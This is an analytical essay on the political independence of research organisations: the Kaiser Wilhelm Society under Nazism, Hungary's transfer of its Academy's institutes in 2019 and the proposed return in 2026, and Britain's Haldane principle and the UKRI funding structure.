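On 7 April 1933 the government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. It required public employers to dismiss political opponents and "non-Aryans", which meant anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent. Despite its title, the law also covered salaried staff and manual workers, and it applied to public corporations and institutions with equivalent status. It also applied to the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, even though the Society was legally a private organization.

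The society negotiated an agreement with the ministries that the law would not apply to nine institutes and other facilities funded mainly from non-public sources. Elsewhere it listed only permanent staff on its own payroll, which left out unpaid researchers, long-term guests and people with outside funding. It also requested exceptions for hardship cases, including secretaries and technicians, but seldom got them. Ash cautions that even the institutes with private money did not entirely spare their "non-Aryan" scientists.

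The law exempted people who had been civil servants before the First World War or had fought at the front. Until the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, this protected many well-known directors but few younger researchers. The exemption explains much of this difference without assuming that the society deliberately sacrificed its junior staff to save its stars, an accusation some historians have made.

### Haber's resignation and Planck's bargains

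Fritz Haber, who had turned his institute over to poison gas research in the First World War, could have kept his post because of his war service. He resigned in protest and died in Basel in 1934. Two of his department heads, Herbert Freundlich and Michael Polanyi, also resigned and emigrated to England.

Max Planck, the society's president, met Hitler on 16 May 1933 to warn him about the effects of the dismissals, and he spoke up for Haber. Hitler did not change course. Planck and his wife wrote the best-known account of the meeting after the war, and historians treat it with caution. A week after the meeting, Planck told the society's general assembly that no German could stand aside and that everyone had to help build up the fatherland, as Hitler had demanded. *Eine Erfolgsgeschichte?* (Hachtmann, 2004) quotes the speech as evidence that Planck identified with the new government's aims.

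That same month the society rearranged its own senate. The administration asked all senators to resign so it could hold early elections. Leading Nazis replaced the politicians of the Weimar Republic, and the physicists Johannes Stark and Philipp Lenard, both committed Nazis, took the places of Haber and the chemist Walther Nernst. Three of the "non-Aryan" senators stayed and the rest had to leave. In return, Planck remained president and the society avoided new statutes for the time being. Friedrich Glum, the society's chief administrator, later called this "self-coordination", after the Nazi term for bringing institutions into line.

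In July 1933 Planck also told the interior minister that the society was willing to put itself systematically at the state's service in "racial hygiene", the German version of eugenics. In October he told one of the society's committees that the society would gladly serve national defence as well.

Planck did defy the government to commemorate Haber. A year after Haber's death, the society and two scientific associations held a memorial in Berlin. Bernhard Rust, the education minister, summoned Planck but did not dare to ban the event, according to the Max Planck Society. Rust forbade professors and civil servants to attend, and some of their wives went instead. The society never publicly protested the dismissals.

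### How many people the society expelled

According to the Max Planck Society, 126 people were dismissed, 104 of them scientists. Its *History of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society under National Socialism* calls all 126 scientists, which is probably a mistake, because the figure of 104 is based on a list of individual names that the historian Reinhard Rürup compiled.

Besides formal dismissals, Rürup counted people whose contracts or scholarships the society did not renew, people who resigned because they saw no future, and people who accepted an invitation abroad and stayed there. "Expelled" is therefore more accurate than "dismissed". A count of dismissal letters would have missed many researchers on short contracts, whom an employer can remove by letting their contracts expire.

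According to Ash, who notes that Rürup considered his list provisional, 92 of the 104 scientists lost their positions on racist grounds and 12 on narrowly political ones. The society lost 10 of its 35 heads of institutes and research units, and 21 of its 65 active scientific members. Three institutes suffered most: Haber's, which lost 24 scientists, including guests; the institute for fibre chemistry, which lost almost its entire staff and closed; and the institute for medical research in Heidelberg. Some other institutes lost almost nobody, so many directors could carry on as before.

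About 60 of the scientists went to the United States or Britain. More than a quarter of the 104 could not continue their research or could do so only under severe restrictions. Two of them, Fritz Duschinsky and Friedrich Epstein, died in concentration camps, as did two women who had worked at the society's headquarters.

### New statutes and two presidents from industry

Planck did not stand for re-election when his term ended, partly because of his age. In 1937 the senate elected Carl Bosch, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who chaired the board of the chemical company IG Farben. The senate also adopted the ministry's statutes, which introduced the leader principle and gave the minister extensive powers to intervene. Glum had to retire at 46, and Ernst Telschow, who had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, took over the administration.

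Bosch disapproved of Hitler's policy towards the Jews, but he suffered from depression and increasingly withdrew from the presidency after the war began. He died in April 1940, and the society had no president for over a year. Rust then appointed the steel industrialist Albert Vögler, who had supported the Nazi Party generously as early as 1932. Vögler had long served the society as a senator and treasurer, so the regime was not imposing an outsider.

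Bosch and Vögler came from industry and, as presidents, might have given the society some independence from the state, but Bosch was too withdrawn and Vögler did not try. Vögler was close to Albert Speer, armaments minister from 1942, and according to Hachtmann got practically everything he wanted from him. Industry's grants to the society rose slightly until 1938, but their share of its income fell because public money grew much faster.

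Telschow carefully cultivated the regime's officials. In 1940 he sent cherries from his garden to Herbert Backe, later the food minister, who became the society's first vice-president the following year. He also encouraged directors to make their own contacts with local party leaders, and this advice eventually became a strict instruction.

### What directors did with their freedom

The regime rarely told a director which experiments to run. Directors knew what the government wanted, drew up their own programmes and looked for sponsors among the ministries and the armed forces. These sponsors competed with one another, often to the directors' advantage.

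The society's official budget nearly doubled between 1936 and 1938, after the government began to prepare the economy for war. By the early 1940s it was about three times as large as in 1933. Over the same period, the budget of the Prussian Academy of Sciences, which had less to offer the military, grew by only about a quarter. The budget of the institute for metals research rose from 84,000 marks in 1936 to 418,400 in 1938. Hachtmann, who compiled these figures, thinks the society's real income was at least a third higher from the late 1930s on, because many institutes had special accounts and secret funds.

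In November 1938, an SS officer on the metals institute's board offered it money from fines that the authorities had imposed on companies. The board welcomed the offer and agreed to distribute the money discreetly, outside the regular budget. In other cases, the administration and a director hid income even from the institute's board.

Aerodynamics research expanded fastest. Ludwig Prandtl's institute and testing station in Göttingen grew from 107 employees in 1933 to about 750 in 1940, and the air ministry paid for most of the work. Prandtl defended several people in political trouble, but he also wrote admiringly of Hitler to a British colleague. By January 1943, Telschow counted 27 of the society's 43 institutes as military, armaments or special enterprises.

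Eugen Fischer, who directed the institute for anthropology, human heredity and eugenics in Berlin, reported in June 1933 that the institute was fully at the new state's disposal. He was not a party member, and some Nazis had denounced him, but Arthur Gütt, a senior health official in the interior ministry, wanted to keep him. Ash quotes Gütt's reasons: no other institute could replace Fischer's, the government needed it to train the doctors who would carry out the 1933 sterilisation law, and a break with such a famous scientist might suggest that science contradicted the government's racial policy.

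Fischer therefore had bargaining power, which he used to secure his institute rather than to restrain the policy. The institute's scientific staff grew from 37 to 56 within about a year. Ernst Rüdin, who directed the society's psychiatric institute in Munich, helped Gütt formulate the law, under which doctors forcibly sterilised up to 400,000 people.

Some scientists supported the regime through smaller gestures. In 1935 the geneticists Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky and Hans Stubbe, neither of them party members, hinted in a medical journal that their work was relevant to racial hygiene, although they did no research on humans. Ash suggests that such gestures may have been enough to keep funding coming.

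From 1940 the regime murdered patients in psychiatric institutions. By 1945, the society's institute for brain research had examined the brains of about 700 victims. Julius Hallervorden, a department head there, also worked as a pathologist for psychiatric institutions in Brandenburg, which connected him directly to the killings. In a few cases, researchers at the society's institutes examined patients before their murder so that they could later study their brains.

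Fischer's successor, Otmar von Verschuer, received blood samples and body parts of murdered prisoners from his former assistant Josef Mengele, a camp doctor at Auschwitz. The institute for plant breeding developed crops for the conquered territories in the east. From 1944 it also ran a breeding station for rubber plants at Auschwitz, using women from the camp as forced labour.

### The historical commission

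For decades after the war, the Max Planck Society celebrated the Nobel Prizes of its predecessor, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, and treated basic research as remote from politics. In 1997 its president, Hubert Markl, appointed a commission to study the Kaiser Wilhelm Society under Nazism and opened the archives to it. Rürup and Wolfgang Schieder, university historians from outside the society, chaired the commission. The Max Planck Society asked for an investigation "without any constraints or institutional bias", although it paid for the work and four of its directors sat on the commission. These ties are not a strong reason to distrust the findings, because the findings badly damaged the society's old account of itself.

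The commission found that scientists had often cooperated "willingly and without compulsion", combining their own interests with the regime's political and military goals. The administration, the directors and most of the staff had offered little serious resistance to the expulsions. The cooperation also extended well beyond eugenics and medicine to metals, silicates, leather, aerodynamics and agriculture.

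The research also confirmed that Adolf Butenandt, the biochemist who later led the Max Planck Society for twelve years, had belonged to the Nazi Party, although he had denied it. It found no evidence for the other accusations against him. In 2001 Markl apologised to survivors of the experiments on twins at Auschwitz. He also apologised for the society's long delay in facing its history.

### Overpowered or willing?

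After 1945 the society's leaders described the Nazi years as a struggle for survival. Otto Hahn, the Max Planck Society's first president, said in 1954 that the independence of its predecessor had at times been in the gravest danger. Butenandt recalled that Planck had compared Nazi rule to a thunderstorm that one could only wait out.

There is evidence of coercion. The government imposed the law on dismissals and would probably have responded to an open refusal by putting a state commissioner in charge. The Nazis had already intervened heavily in the universities and the Prussian Academy of Arts. Oskar Vogt, who had founded the institute for brain research, lost his post because he opposed them. A ministry wrote the statutes of 1937, and in 1940 the army took control of large parts of the physics institute.

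Hachtmann rejects the idea that the Kaiser Wilhelm Society was struggling to survive. He considers it successful until the heavy bombing of 1942/43 by the usual institutional measures, such as money, new institutes and prestige, but says this success involved grave moral compromises. He also notes that eight of its institutes were secretly working for the German army by 1929, largely without payment, so many scientists saw nothing new in military research after 1933. In extensive archival research, he found no sign before 1943/44 that the administration wanted to change course.

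The growing budget is weaker evidence of willingness than it looks, because a government preparing for war would have paid for metals research whatever the director thought of it. Planck's offers of 1933 are better evidence, since he made them four years before the new statutes gave the minister formal control. But he may still have acted partly out of fear, because he was trying to protect the society from intervention.

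Coercion explains the dismissals, though not why so few colleagues objected. It explains much less about the research. No law required a neuropathologist to collect the brains of murdered patients, and the directors who sought military contracts were mostly pursuing work they wanted to do. The society's leadership also changed, from Planck, who tried to preserve some independence, to Vögler, who later actively supported the regime.

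### Why the structure gave so little protection

In 1933, institutes with mainly private income could negotiate exemptions from the law, at least at first, while those that relied on the state could not. Inflation had destroyed the society's endowment, so it had no money of its own to keep paying people whom the government wanted it to dismiss.

Planck and Glum defended the institution. They saved its name, Planck's presidency and, until 1937, its statutes. They could regard this as doing their duty because nothing obliged them to put the staff first. A president who had to account to the researchers for each expulsion might also have failed, but he could not have counted the society's survival as a success in itself.

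Directors also arranged military work themselves. In December 1933 Körber, who directed the institute for iron research, refused to tell the society's administration what he was doing for the army ministry or how much it paid, because the ministry had sworn him to secrecy. When directors kept such work secret, a president who wanted the society to refuse it would not have known which projects existed.

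The director principle made it easier for self-governance to fail. Ash notes that some people reinterpreted the director's position as "master in the house" to be a version of the Nazi leader principle. He agrees with the historian Richard Beyler that directors accepted the exclusion of Jewish colleagues as a bureaucratic formality partly to preserve continuity and their own authority. A director free to ignore a minister's favourite subject could also offer that minister his services, and his colleagues had no established way to stop him.

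### What changed after 1945

The American authorities considered the Kaiser Wilhelm Society a threat to peace and wanted to dissolve it. The British preferred to keep the institutes under a new name, and the other western Allies eventually agreed. The Max Planck Society took over most of the old staff, and Telschow ran its administration until 1960. Beyler studied 87 cases of scientists and other staff who faced removal over their Nazi past, and found that most dismissals, at least in the American zone, did not last. Few of the people expelled after 1933 came back, and the administration disputed or delayed their claims for compensation.

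Hallervorden and Hugo Spatz, another department head from the Nazi years, moved into the brain research institute's new building in Frankfurt in 1961. They brought their collection of brain specimens with them, according to the Max Planck Society. The society buried the specimens in 1990.

The legal and financial structure changed more than the staff did. The constitution and joint federal and state funding now partly protect the society from a hostile minister, but they would protect it less if one party controlled both levels of government.

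Directors also have less room to make private deals because they now normally need the Executive Committee's consent to accept outside money. Under this rule, Körber could not have hidden his contracts from the society's leaders. The Max Planck Society (2010) reported that its president, Peter Gruss, had set up an ethics commission in response to the history of research crimes.

These changes have done less for researchers whom the society itself wants to dismiss, as Ghassan Hage's case showed. The constitutional guarantee would help most if a government openly ordered an expulsion, and less if the society's leaders quietly let a contract run out in the hope of avoiding a conflict with the government.

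## How Hungary took research institutes from its Academy, and the plan to return them

A government can take over a research organisation without dictatorial powers. In July 2019 the Hungarian parliament passed a law that moved 15 research centres and institutes out of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences and put them under a board appointed by the prime minister. The constitution named the Academy and protected its scientific freedom, but the Constitutional Court let the law stand. A new government now wants to return the institutes to the Academy.

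### What protected the Academy

The Academy is a body of scholars who elect their own members. A 1994 act made it self-governing and gave it its own property. As the Hungarian Constitutional Court's *Decision 30/2022. (XII. 6.) AB* (2022) explains, the act also made running a research network one of the Academy's public tasks. It entitled the institutes to a basic grant that had to keep pace with their tasks and required the government to consult the Academy about laws that directly affected them.

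The network consisted of ten research centres and five independent institutes with almost 5,000 researchers and support staff, according to a June 2019 letter to members of parliament from László Lovász, president of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. A council of 15 evaluated the institutes' work and made some of the decisions. The government sent three people to the council, but they could only advise. On paper, Hungarian ministers therefore had less say than German ministers have in the Max Planck Society, where politicians have a vote in the Senate.

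The Academy was weaker financially. Members of parliament who challenged the 2019 law pointed out that almost half of the institutes' research spending came from project grants and other outside sources. The operating budget they received from the state did not fully cover wages.

The Academy's legal protection was also weaker than it looked. Hungary regulates some important matters through "cardinal" laws, which need a two-thirds majority, but no cardinal law defined the Academy's status in detail. Such a law would not have helped much in 2019. Science|Business' *Parliament votes to give Hungarian government control over Academy of Sciences* (2019) notes that Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had won two-thirds of the seats the year before.

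### First the budget, then the institutes

According to the minutes that Lovász quoted in his letter, László Palkovics, the minister for innovation and technology, told the Academy's presidium on 15 June 2018 that the government did not want to cut the Academy's budget, take away its institutes or limit them to topics useful for technology. He called the institutes national treasures.

The budget act for 2019 nevertheless gave the institutes' money to Palkovics's ministry. Lovász complained that nobody had consulted the Academy, that funding had become unpredictable and that researchers could no longer win international grants. The last claim was exaggerated, because the Academy's Rényi Institute of Mathematics had recently won a large grant from the European Research Council. But losing control of the money weakened the Academy's bargaining position, because it now needed the ministry's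 funding to keep its institutes running while it negotiated over who should control them.

The negotiations lasted several months. The Academy's General Assembly voted to keep the network but offered to let a body that included government representatives manage it. The Academy also wanted the network's researchers to have seats on any new board, but the government did not agree. When the government submitted its bills on 4 June 2019, the Hungarian Academy of Sciences (2019) objected that the government had still given it no reason for taking the network. Lovász added that the government had not sent the Academy the impact analysis that Hungarian law required.

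Parliament passed the law on 2 July with 131 votes in favour. On 1 September a new organisation, the Eötvös Loránd Research Network (ELKH, from its Hungarian initials), took control of the institutes.

### The government's case

The government promised more research and more funding, with a focus on applied work. It wanted every forint spent on research to bring concrete returns for the economy and eventually for society. Researchers would compete for funds in a single performance-based system. The government also claimed that the institutes would gain autonomy, because parliament, rather than a body of elected scholars, would control them.

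Part of this argument is reasonable. Academicians elect one another, so outsiders had little influence over how the Academy ran a network that taxpayers largely paid for. The Constitutional Court later agreed that the state may control public money and must have some say in the basic structure of research.

The claim about autonomy is much weaker, because the prime minister appointed the board. Lovász also disputed the economic argument, saying in Daily News Hungary's *MTA* that taking the institutes away from the Academy would not in itself cure Hungary's low level of innovation.

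### A German model?

The government said it was following proven international practice and cited German research organisations, including the Max Planck Society. The comparison was fair in one respect, because no academy of scholars runs the Max Planck institutes. Separating institutes from an academy therefore need not make them less free. But the Max Planck Society and the Hungarian body that took over the institutes differ in who chooses the people in charge.

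ELKH's board had 13 members. The minister nominated six, the Academy's president nominated six, and they nominated the chair together, according to Index's *Hungarian Academy of Sciences turns to Constitutional Court* (2019). The prime minister appointed all 13, at least two-thirds of whom had to be scientists.

| | Max Planck Society | ELKH, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Private association that adopts its own statutes | Public body created by parliament |
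| Choice of top body | Members elect most senators | Prime minister appoints the whole board |
| Government's share | Five of 45 senators are politicians in office | Minister nominates six of 13 members and has a say in the chair |
| Choice of president | Two-thirds of the Senate | Joint nomination, then appointment by the prime minister |
| Closing an institute | Two-thirds of the Senate | Seven of 13 board members |
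| Researchers' role | Seats in the Senate and strong influence on appointments | No reserved seats for the network's researchers |
| Main public funders | Federal government and 16 states | National government |

The board chose the heads of the research centres, approved the centres' goals and set the framework for their budgets. The minister's six nominees needed only one more vote to close a centre or appoint its head. Scientific panels only advised the board. Under the old rules, committees for the three main fields of science had drafted proposals that the Academy's council could accept or reject but not rewrite.

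ELKH's first president was Miklós Maróth, a scholar of Arabic and classics and a close ally of Orbán. The Academy had a say in his selection through the joint nomination, but by then it had little bargaining power. In his first letter to the researchers' union, Maróth asked what should be done about researchers with several jobs who earned more than ministers. He admitted he had not yet visited the institutes.

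### What the Constitutional Court protected

Sixty members of parliament and the Academy separately asked the Constitutional Court to annul the law retroactively. They argued that it violated the constitution's protection of the Academy's scientific freedom, because without its institutes the Academy had no research left for that freedom to protect. They also argued that the law expropriated the Academy's buildings, because the Academy had to let ELKH use them free of charge and with no time limit. The members of parliament added that the new board endangered the researchers' own freedom.

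The court decided in December 2022, more than three years after the institutes had left the Academy. It ruled that the constitution protects the Academy as an institution and its freedom in the tasks that parliament gives it. But parliament may give one of those tasks to another body, and the constitution does not prescribe who runs research institutes. The state only has to ensure that research is free in whatever organisation it creates.

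The Academy did slightly better on property. The court found no expropriation, because the Academy was still the legal owner, but it ruled that parliament had failed to regulate the relationship properly and gave parliament until 30 June 2023 to do so. The deadline seems to have had little effect. According to the explanatory note to the government's 2026 bill, the use of the buildings was unsatisfactorily regulated from 2019 to 2026 (reported in Ancsy, 2026, *Benyújtották a tudományos kutatóhálózat kapcsolatos törvények módosítását a parlamentnek*).

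The court also required the board to respect the freedom of science when deciding scientific questions. If the board had stopped a researcher from studying migration, for example, the researcher could have relied on this requirement. It offered less protection if the board closed a centre for financial reasons or chose a cautious director. The prime minister also kept the power to appoint the board.

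The ruling implies that a constitution can protect research from interference without protecting the organisation that has kept interference out, although the Academy had treated the two as one. Under this reading, the Academy's institutes were not secure even though the constitution named the Academy.

### HUN-REN and the 2024 law

ELKH took the name HUN-REN in 2023, and in 2024 the government proposed a separate law for it. HUN-REN's president, Balázs Gulyás, said that the network had consulted its employees extensively and that all the institute heads welcomed the draft. The Academy Staff Forum, an association known for criticising the Orbán government's science policy, disputed this. It quoted an earlier announcement in which HUN-REN said it had received the draft on 7 November, according to HUN-REN's *Let's Stick to the Facts!* (2024). Less than five weeks later, a parliamentary committee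 was proposing amendments.

The committee's text, published by the Hungarian parliament (Országgyűlés, 2024), barred members of parliament, senior political office-holders and government commissioners from the governing board. This was stricter than the Max Planck Society's statutes, but it did not stop politicians from choosing the board's members. In its opinion on the draft, the Hungarian Academy of Sciences objected that the board was supposed to elect the president, yet the founding document had to name the person the prime minister had picked. The Academy wanted the prime minister to choose only from joint proposals by the minister and the Academy's president.

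Researchers inside the network also criticized the law. The *Statement on the Future of the HUN-REN Hungarian Research Network*, from the Wigner Research Centre, the network's large physics centre, argues that the law hardly reflects the principle of self-governance.

The heads of the institutes had a practical reason to cooperate, since their institutes had spent five years in buildings with a disputed legal status. In December 2024 the Academy's president proposed selling the buildings to the state, which intended to pass them on to HUN-REN free of charge. In an open letter published by HUN-REN, the heads asked the Academy's General Assembly to vote for the sale. They may reasonably have cared more about settling the dispute than about who won it.

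### More money, and four centres fewer

In October 2025 HUN-REN became an independent organisation with a special legal status. Its annual state funding rose from 40 billion forints in 2024 to 89 billion (about €240 million) in 2026, according to Német (2026). In December 2025 it signed a 25-year framework agreement with the government on funding.

The Orbán government had thus kept its promise of more money, though late. But it had also moved four research centres in the humanities and social sciences out of the network and into Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest. In June 2025 the presidium of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences (2025) unanimously adopted a resolution on what it called the dissolution of the network. Two weeks earlier, Academia Europaea (2025), a European association of scholars, had endorsed the wider reform.

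In 2019, Dezső Miklós, then deputy director of the Rényi Institute, told Science|Business that the biggest danger for the humanities and social sciences was that the government would kill them off or limit them to areas that Palkovics considered successful. Other researchers feared for independent work on subjects such as migration and the economy. The later transfer does not prove that the government wanted to silence anyone, and universities can protect research too. But the staff did badly financially. According to the Staff Forum's statement in Gondola's *Egy miniszter menesztését követeli az Akadémiai Dolgozók Fóruma* (2026), the four centres have about 1,200 employees, and their senior research fellows take home less than 400,000 forints (about €1,070) a month in basic pay.

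It is hard to tell whether the takeover made research better or worse. Before the takeover, the Academy reported that its network included 11 of the 18 Hungarian organisations most successful in winning European Research Council grants. In 2019 Maróth complained that Hungary produced far fewer papers than the Czech Republic. A researcher replied that Hungarian papers were cited more often, although Hungary spent a smaller share of its national income on research.

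HUN-REN later conceded that the restructuring begun in 2019 had not achieved the expected results, citing an audit by around 100 experts that started in early 2024. This is awkward for the Orbán government, which had justified the takeover by promising better performance. But HUN-REN was arguing for another restructuring, so it had a reason to find fault with the existing one. This evidence includes no comparison of the same institutes before and after 2019 and no count of the researchers who left. Later comparisons will be difficult because the network's funding more than doubled in two years while four of its centres moved elsewhere.

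### The new government and the network's leaders

Fidesz lost power after the April 2026 election. The new government, led by the Tisza party, promised in its programme to restore the autonomy of science and the professional independence of the Academy and the institutes. In May its science minister, Zoltán Tanács, publicly called on Gulyás and the network's chief executive, Roland Jakab, to resign. He argued that tensions inside the network could not be resolved under them.

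In July the ministry and the Hungarian Academy of Sciences announced that the network could return to the Academy by the end of October. HUN-REN's leaders were also publicly urged not to obstruct the change, and replied on 21 July that they were committed to cooperating (HUN-REN, 2026). They were less accommodating about the reasons for the reform, and after the Academy set out 11 principles for it in August, HUN-REN answered that most of them already applied in the network (HUN-REN, 2026).

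Gulyás and Jakab left on 21 October by mutual agreement, and András Stipsicz, the head of the Rényi Institute, became interim president on the government's proposal. Portfolio's *Hatott a kormányzati nyomás* (2026) attributed the departures to government pressure in its headline.

One can defend Tanács's method on the grounds that the previous government had shaped the network's leadership and that a reform needs leaders who support it, but a minister who wanted obedient institutes could use the same method. The 25-year funding agreement gave the people who had signed up to it less than a year of protection. Secure funding does not by itself prevent an institute's leadership from changing with the government.

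### The bill of November 2026

The government published its draft bill on 13 November and submitted it to parliament on 17 November, four days before the public consultation was due to end. The network would keep its legal identity but be renamed the Research Network of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences. The bill would abolish the posts of chief executive and of vice-presidents for individual fields of science, according to *Magyar Tudományos Akadémia Kutatóhálózat néven működik tovább a HUN-REN* (Grica, 2026).

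Péter Horváth, the state secretary for science policy, described the main provisions, which Ancsy (2026), in *Bocsánatkérésre szólította fel az Akadémiai Dolgozók Fórumát a tudománypolitikáért felelős államtitkár*, reports:

- The Academy would issue the network's founding document, approve its annual plan and have to consent before anyone could open or close an institute.
- The governing board would have 11 voting members, at least ten of them with a scientific degree. The Academy would choose three and the researchers' union one.
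- The Academy and the minister would jointly propose the president. Politicians could not join the board until a year after leaving office.
- The network's money would become part of the Academy's section of the state budget, and the four centres at ELTE would return.

This would give the Academy much more control than it has had since 2019, and the union's vote is new. But as Stipsicz stressed, it would not restore the old system. The Academy, the union and the president would have at most five of the 11 votes, so the board's independence would depend heavily on who chose the other members. The minister would also keep a say in who became president.

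The Staff Forum wants the government to withdraw the bill and dismiss Tanács. *Tanács Zoltán lemondását követeli az Akadémiai Dolgozók Fóruma* (Bede, 2026) reports the Forum's claim that more than half of the bill overlaps with the law drafted under the previous minister, Balázs Hankó. The overlap alone is a weak objection, because the bill amends that law and keeps the same organisation running. The Forum's more specific complaint is that the bill repeats, almost word for word, conflict-of-interest rules that the EU rejected when Hankó offered them to get Hungarian universities back into the Erasmus and Horizon programmes.

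Horváth accused the Forum of making false claims and demanded an apology on behalf of about 5,000 researchers. He said the ministry had been consulting scientists, including the Forum's leaders, since May and had worked through 189 pages of comments from the official consultation within government. He also dismissed the Forum as an association with only a few members. That may be a fair reason to question whom it represents, but researchers had not chosen the state secretary to speak for them either.

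Horváth also promised about 4 billion forints to settle pay at the four centres and a 7.5 percent increase for the network in 2027. Német puts the new total at 90.8 billion forints, which is only 2 percent more than the 89 billion reported for 2026, so the two percentages are probably based on different baselines.

Even with a well-designed board, the Academy could lose the institutes again after another change of government. Parliament would again make the network one of the Academy's public tasks, but under the 2022 ruling a later parliament could take that task away. It could also repeal any requirement that the Academy consent to closing an institute.

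Hungarian news reports up to 20 November 2026 mention no vote on the bill. If parliament passes it, the Forum plans to ask Hungary's president not to sign it. The Forum's president, Viktor Lőrincz, fears that Hankó's model will survive. The headline of *„Ahogy a Fidesz csinálta korábban* (Tari, 2026) compares the new government's approach to the way Fidesz used to act, "by force".

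## Arm's-length funding in Britain: the Haldane principle

Hungary's Academy lost its institutes even though the constitution named it. Britain has no single written constitution, and it relies mainly on a convention called the Haldane principle to keep ministers away from individual research grants. Under this convention, researchers choose which proposals to fund. Parliament put a version of it into law in 2017. The principle protects researchers' choice of projects much better than their choice of subjects.

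### What Haldane proposed in 1918

Richard Burdon Haldane was a lawyer and politician who served twice as Lord Chancellor. His 1918 report covered the whole machinery of government. One of its main ideas was to organise departments by function, such as a ministry for education rather than one for children.

The report also covered research. In 1915 the government had set up a Department of Scientific and Industrial Research with its own advisory council, and Haldane recommended a similar structure for medical research. According to LSE's *Lessons from the past* (2019), he wanted research councils to exist alongside departments' own research, with different work and a different kind of control for each. For example, a health ministry that needed to know whether a town's water was safe would find out for itself. The UK AI Security Institute is a modern example of research run by a department.

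Haldane therefore accepted that ministers would direct much public research. He did not set a general rule that scientists should decide how to spend the money.

### An invented tradition

The historian David Edgerton looked for the origin of the phrase in *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy*. In 1962 the head of the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research published a very full account of his department that never mentioned a Haldane principle. When Edgerton searched the parliamentary record, *Nature* and a large archive of academic journals, he found only two earlier principles of that name: the rule about organising departments, and a scientific idea of Haldane's nephew, the biologist J.B.S. Haldane.

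Edgerton concludes that Lord Hailsham, the Conservative minister in charge of the research councils, invented the science-policy version of the Haldane principle in 1963. In 1964 Hailsham used it against the new Labour government's Ministry of Technology, which took industrial research away from an independent council. His version protected councils of "industrialists, scientists and other eminent persons", so even then it did not put scientists in sole charge.

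People have invoked the Haldane principle whenever a government has tried to change the system, and its meaning has changed each time. In 2009 the minister responsible for science, John Denham, defended what he called the fundamental elements of Haldane: researchers should settle detailed priorities, the government should set the overall strategy, and the research councils should guard the independence of science. Edgerton replied that the first element would have suited Elena Ceaușescu, the wife of Romania's dictator, and that the government would appoint the guardians.

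A few years later the government stretched the principle further. According to the science-policy blog Soft Machines, it declared that Haldane "recognises the legitimate role of Ministers" in large, long-term investment decisions, which at the time included founding new research institutes. Ministers could now cite the Haldane principle to justify choosing institutes, although Hailsham had used the phrase to keep a ministry out of research.

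Edgerton's case against dating the principle to 1918 is convincing. It does less to undermine the practice, because he also describes a strong sense in Britain between the wars that government should pay for universities without running them. Defenders can give up the claim about 1918 and keep the rule, and Edgerton himself treats the principle's merits as a separate question from its origins. Vagueness is a bigger problem for them, because if ministers and their critics can both cite the principle in the same dispute, it won't settle much until somebody defines it in writing.

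### What the 2017 Act says

The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* wrote the Haldane principle into law. It also created UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together seven research councils, a body that supports innovative companies, and Research England, which funds English universities.

Section 103 defines the Haldane principle as the idea that decisions on individual proposals are best made after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. The definition does not mention ministers or specify who makes the decision. UKRI's *Our relationship with the government* gives a stronger version, in which independent experts evaluate proposals and UKRI makes decisions independently of government.

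The minister must "have regard to" the principle when she gives UKRI its grant, attaches conditions or issues a direction. In English law that normally means she has to consider it properly, after which she may still decide against it if she has a reason. Her powers are broad:

- Under section 101 she decides the size of the grant and its conditions. She can reserve part of it for a particular council and reclaim money if UKRI breaks the conditions.
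- Under section 102 she can direct UKRI on how to allocate or spend the grant, and UKRI must comply.
- Under section 92 she can add or abolish a council by regulations.
- She appoints UKRI's board. Naomi Weir, who followed the bill through Parliament for a science lobby group, notes that the final text lengthened the list of experience she should consider when doing so.

Research England has better protection. It gives most of its research money to universities as block grants, and the Act bars the minister from framing conditions or directions on these grants by reference to particular research programmes or to the criteria for appointing academic staff. Her requirements must also apply to every university, or to every university of a specified description. If she disliked one university's work on migration, she could not lawfully tell Research England to fund that university only if it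 closed the programme. For project grants, where the Haldane principle applies, she only has to consider the principle before acting.

The distinction between a priority and a project is clear in extreme cases. A minister who sets aside £50 million for battery research has chosen a priority. If she then tells a council to fund one team in Sheffield, or to reject a proposal that reviewers ranked first, she is making a decision about a project. But she would still formally be choosing priorities if she described the battery programme so narrowly that only the Sheffield team could win, or ended a programme that supports a single laboratory.

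### From the Treasury to one grant

Suppose a computer scientist asks the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) for a grant to study why language models give false answers. The table shows how funding could reach her, using the four-year totals in UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*.

| Stage | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | How ministers can steer |
|---|---|---|
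| All public research and development | £86 billion | They set the total in the Spending Review |
| The science department | £58.5 billion | They divide the total between departments |
| UKRI | £38.6 billion | The science minister sets the grant and its conditions |
| Curiosity-driven research | £14.5 billion | The department defined the spending categories |
| Grants for ideas that applicants propose | £3.3 billion | The minister appoints UKRI's board and can direct how it allocates money |
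| EPSRC's part of those grants | £1.17 billion | The same powers apply, and she can reserve money for one council |
| The computer scientist's grant | Perhaps £1 million | She must have regard to the Haldane principle before intervening |

Grants for ideas that applicants propose make up less than 9 percent of UKRI's budget. Another 23 percent, £8.9 billion, is quality-related funding, the block grant that English universities divide for themselves. Researchers or their universities therefore mainly decide what to study with roughly a third of the budget. Research councils also spend most of the money for government priorities, and reviewers can judge those proposals too, but only after someone else has chosen the field.

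Existing commitments limit what a new minister can do quickly. UKRI (2025) explained that by the start of a financial year, nearly all of that year's money has already been legally committed, published in funding calls, or allocated in ministerial announcements. This protects current grant holders from a sudden change of policy, but it also lets a minister tie up future money simply by announcing how it will be spent.

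### Four buckets

Until 2025 UKRI published a total budget for each council. In December 2025 it instead divided its money between four "buckets" (Times Higher Education, *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*, 2025). The science department had defined the first three.

| Bucket | 2026/27, £ million | 2029/30, £ million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | −0.4% |
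| Government and societal priorities | 1,924 | 2,176 | +13.1% |
| Innovative companies | 1,638 | 1,945 | +18.7% |
| Shared needs such as training and facilities | 2,004 | 2,227 | +11.1% |
| Total | 9,220 | 9,986 | +8.3% |

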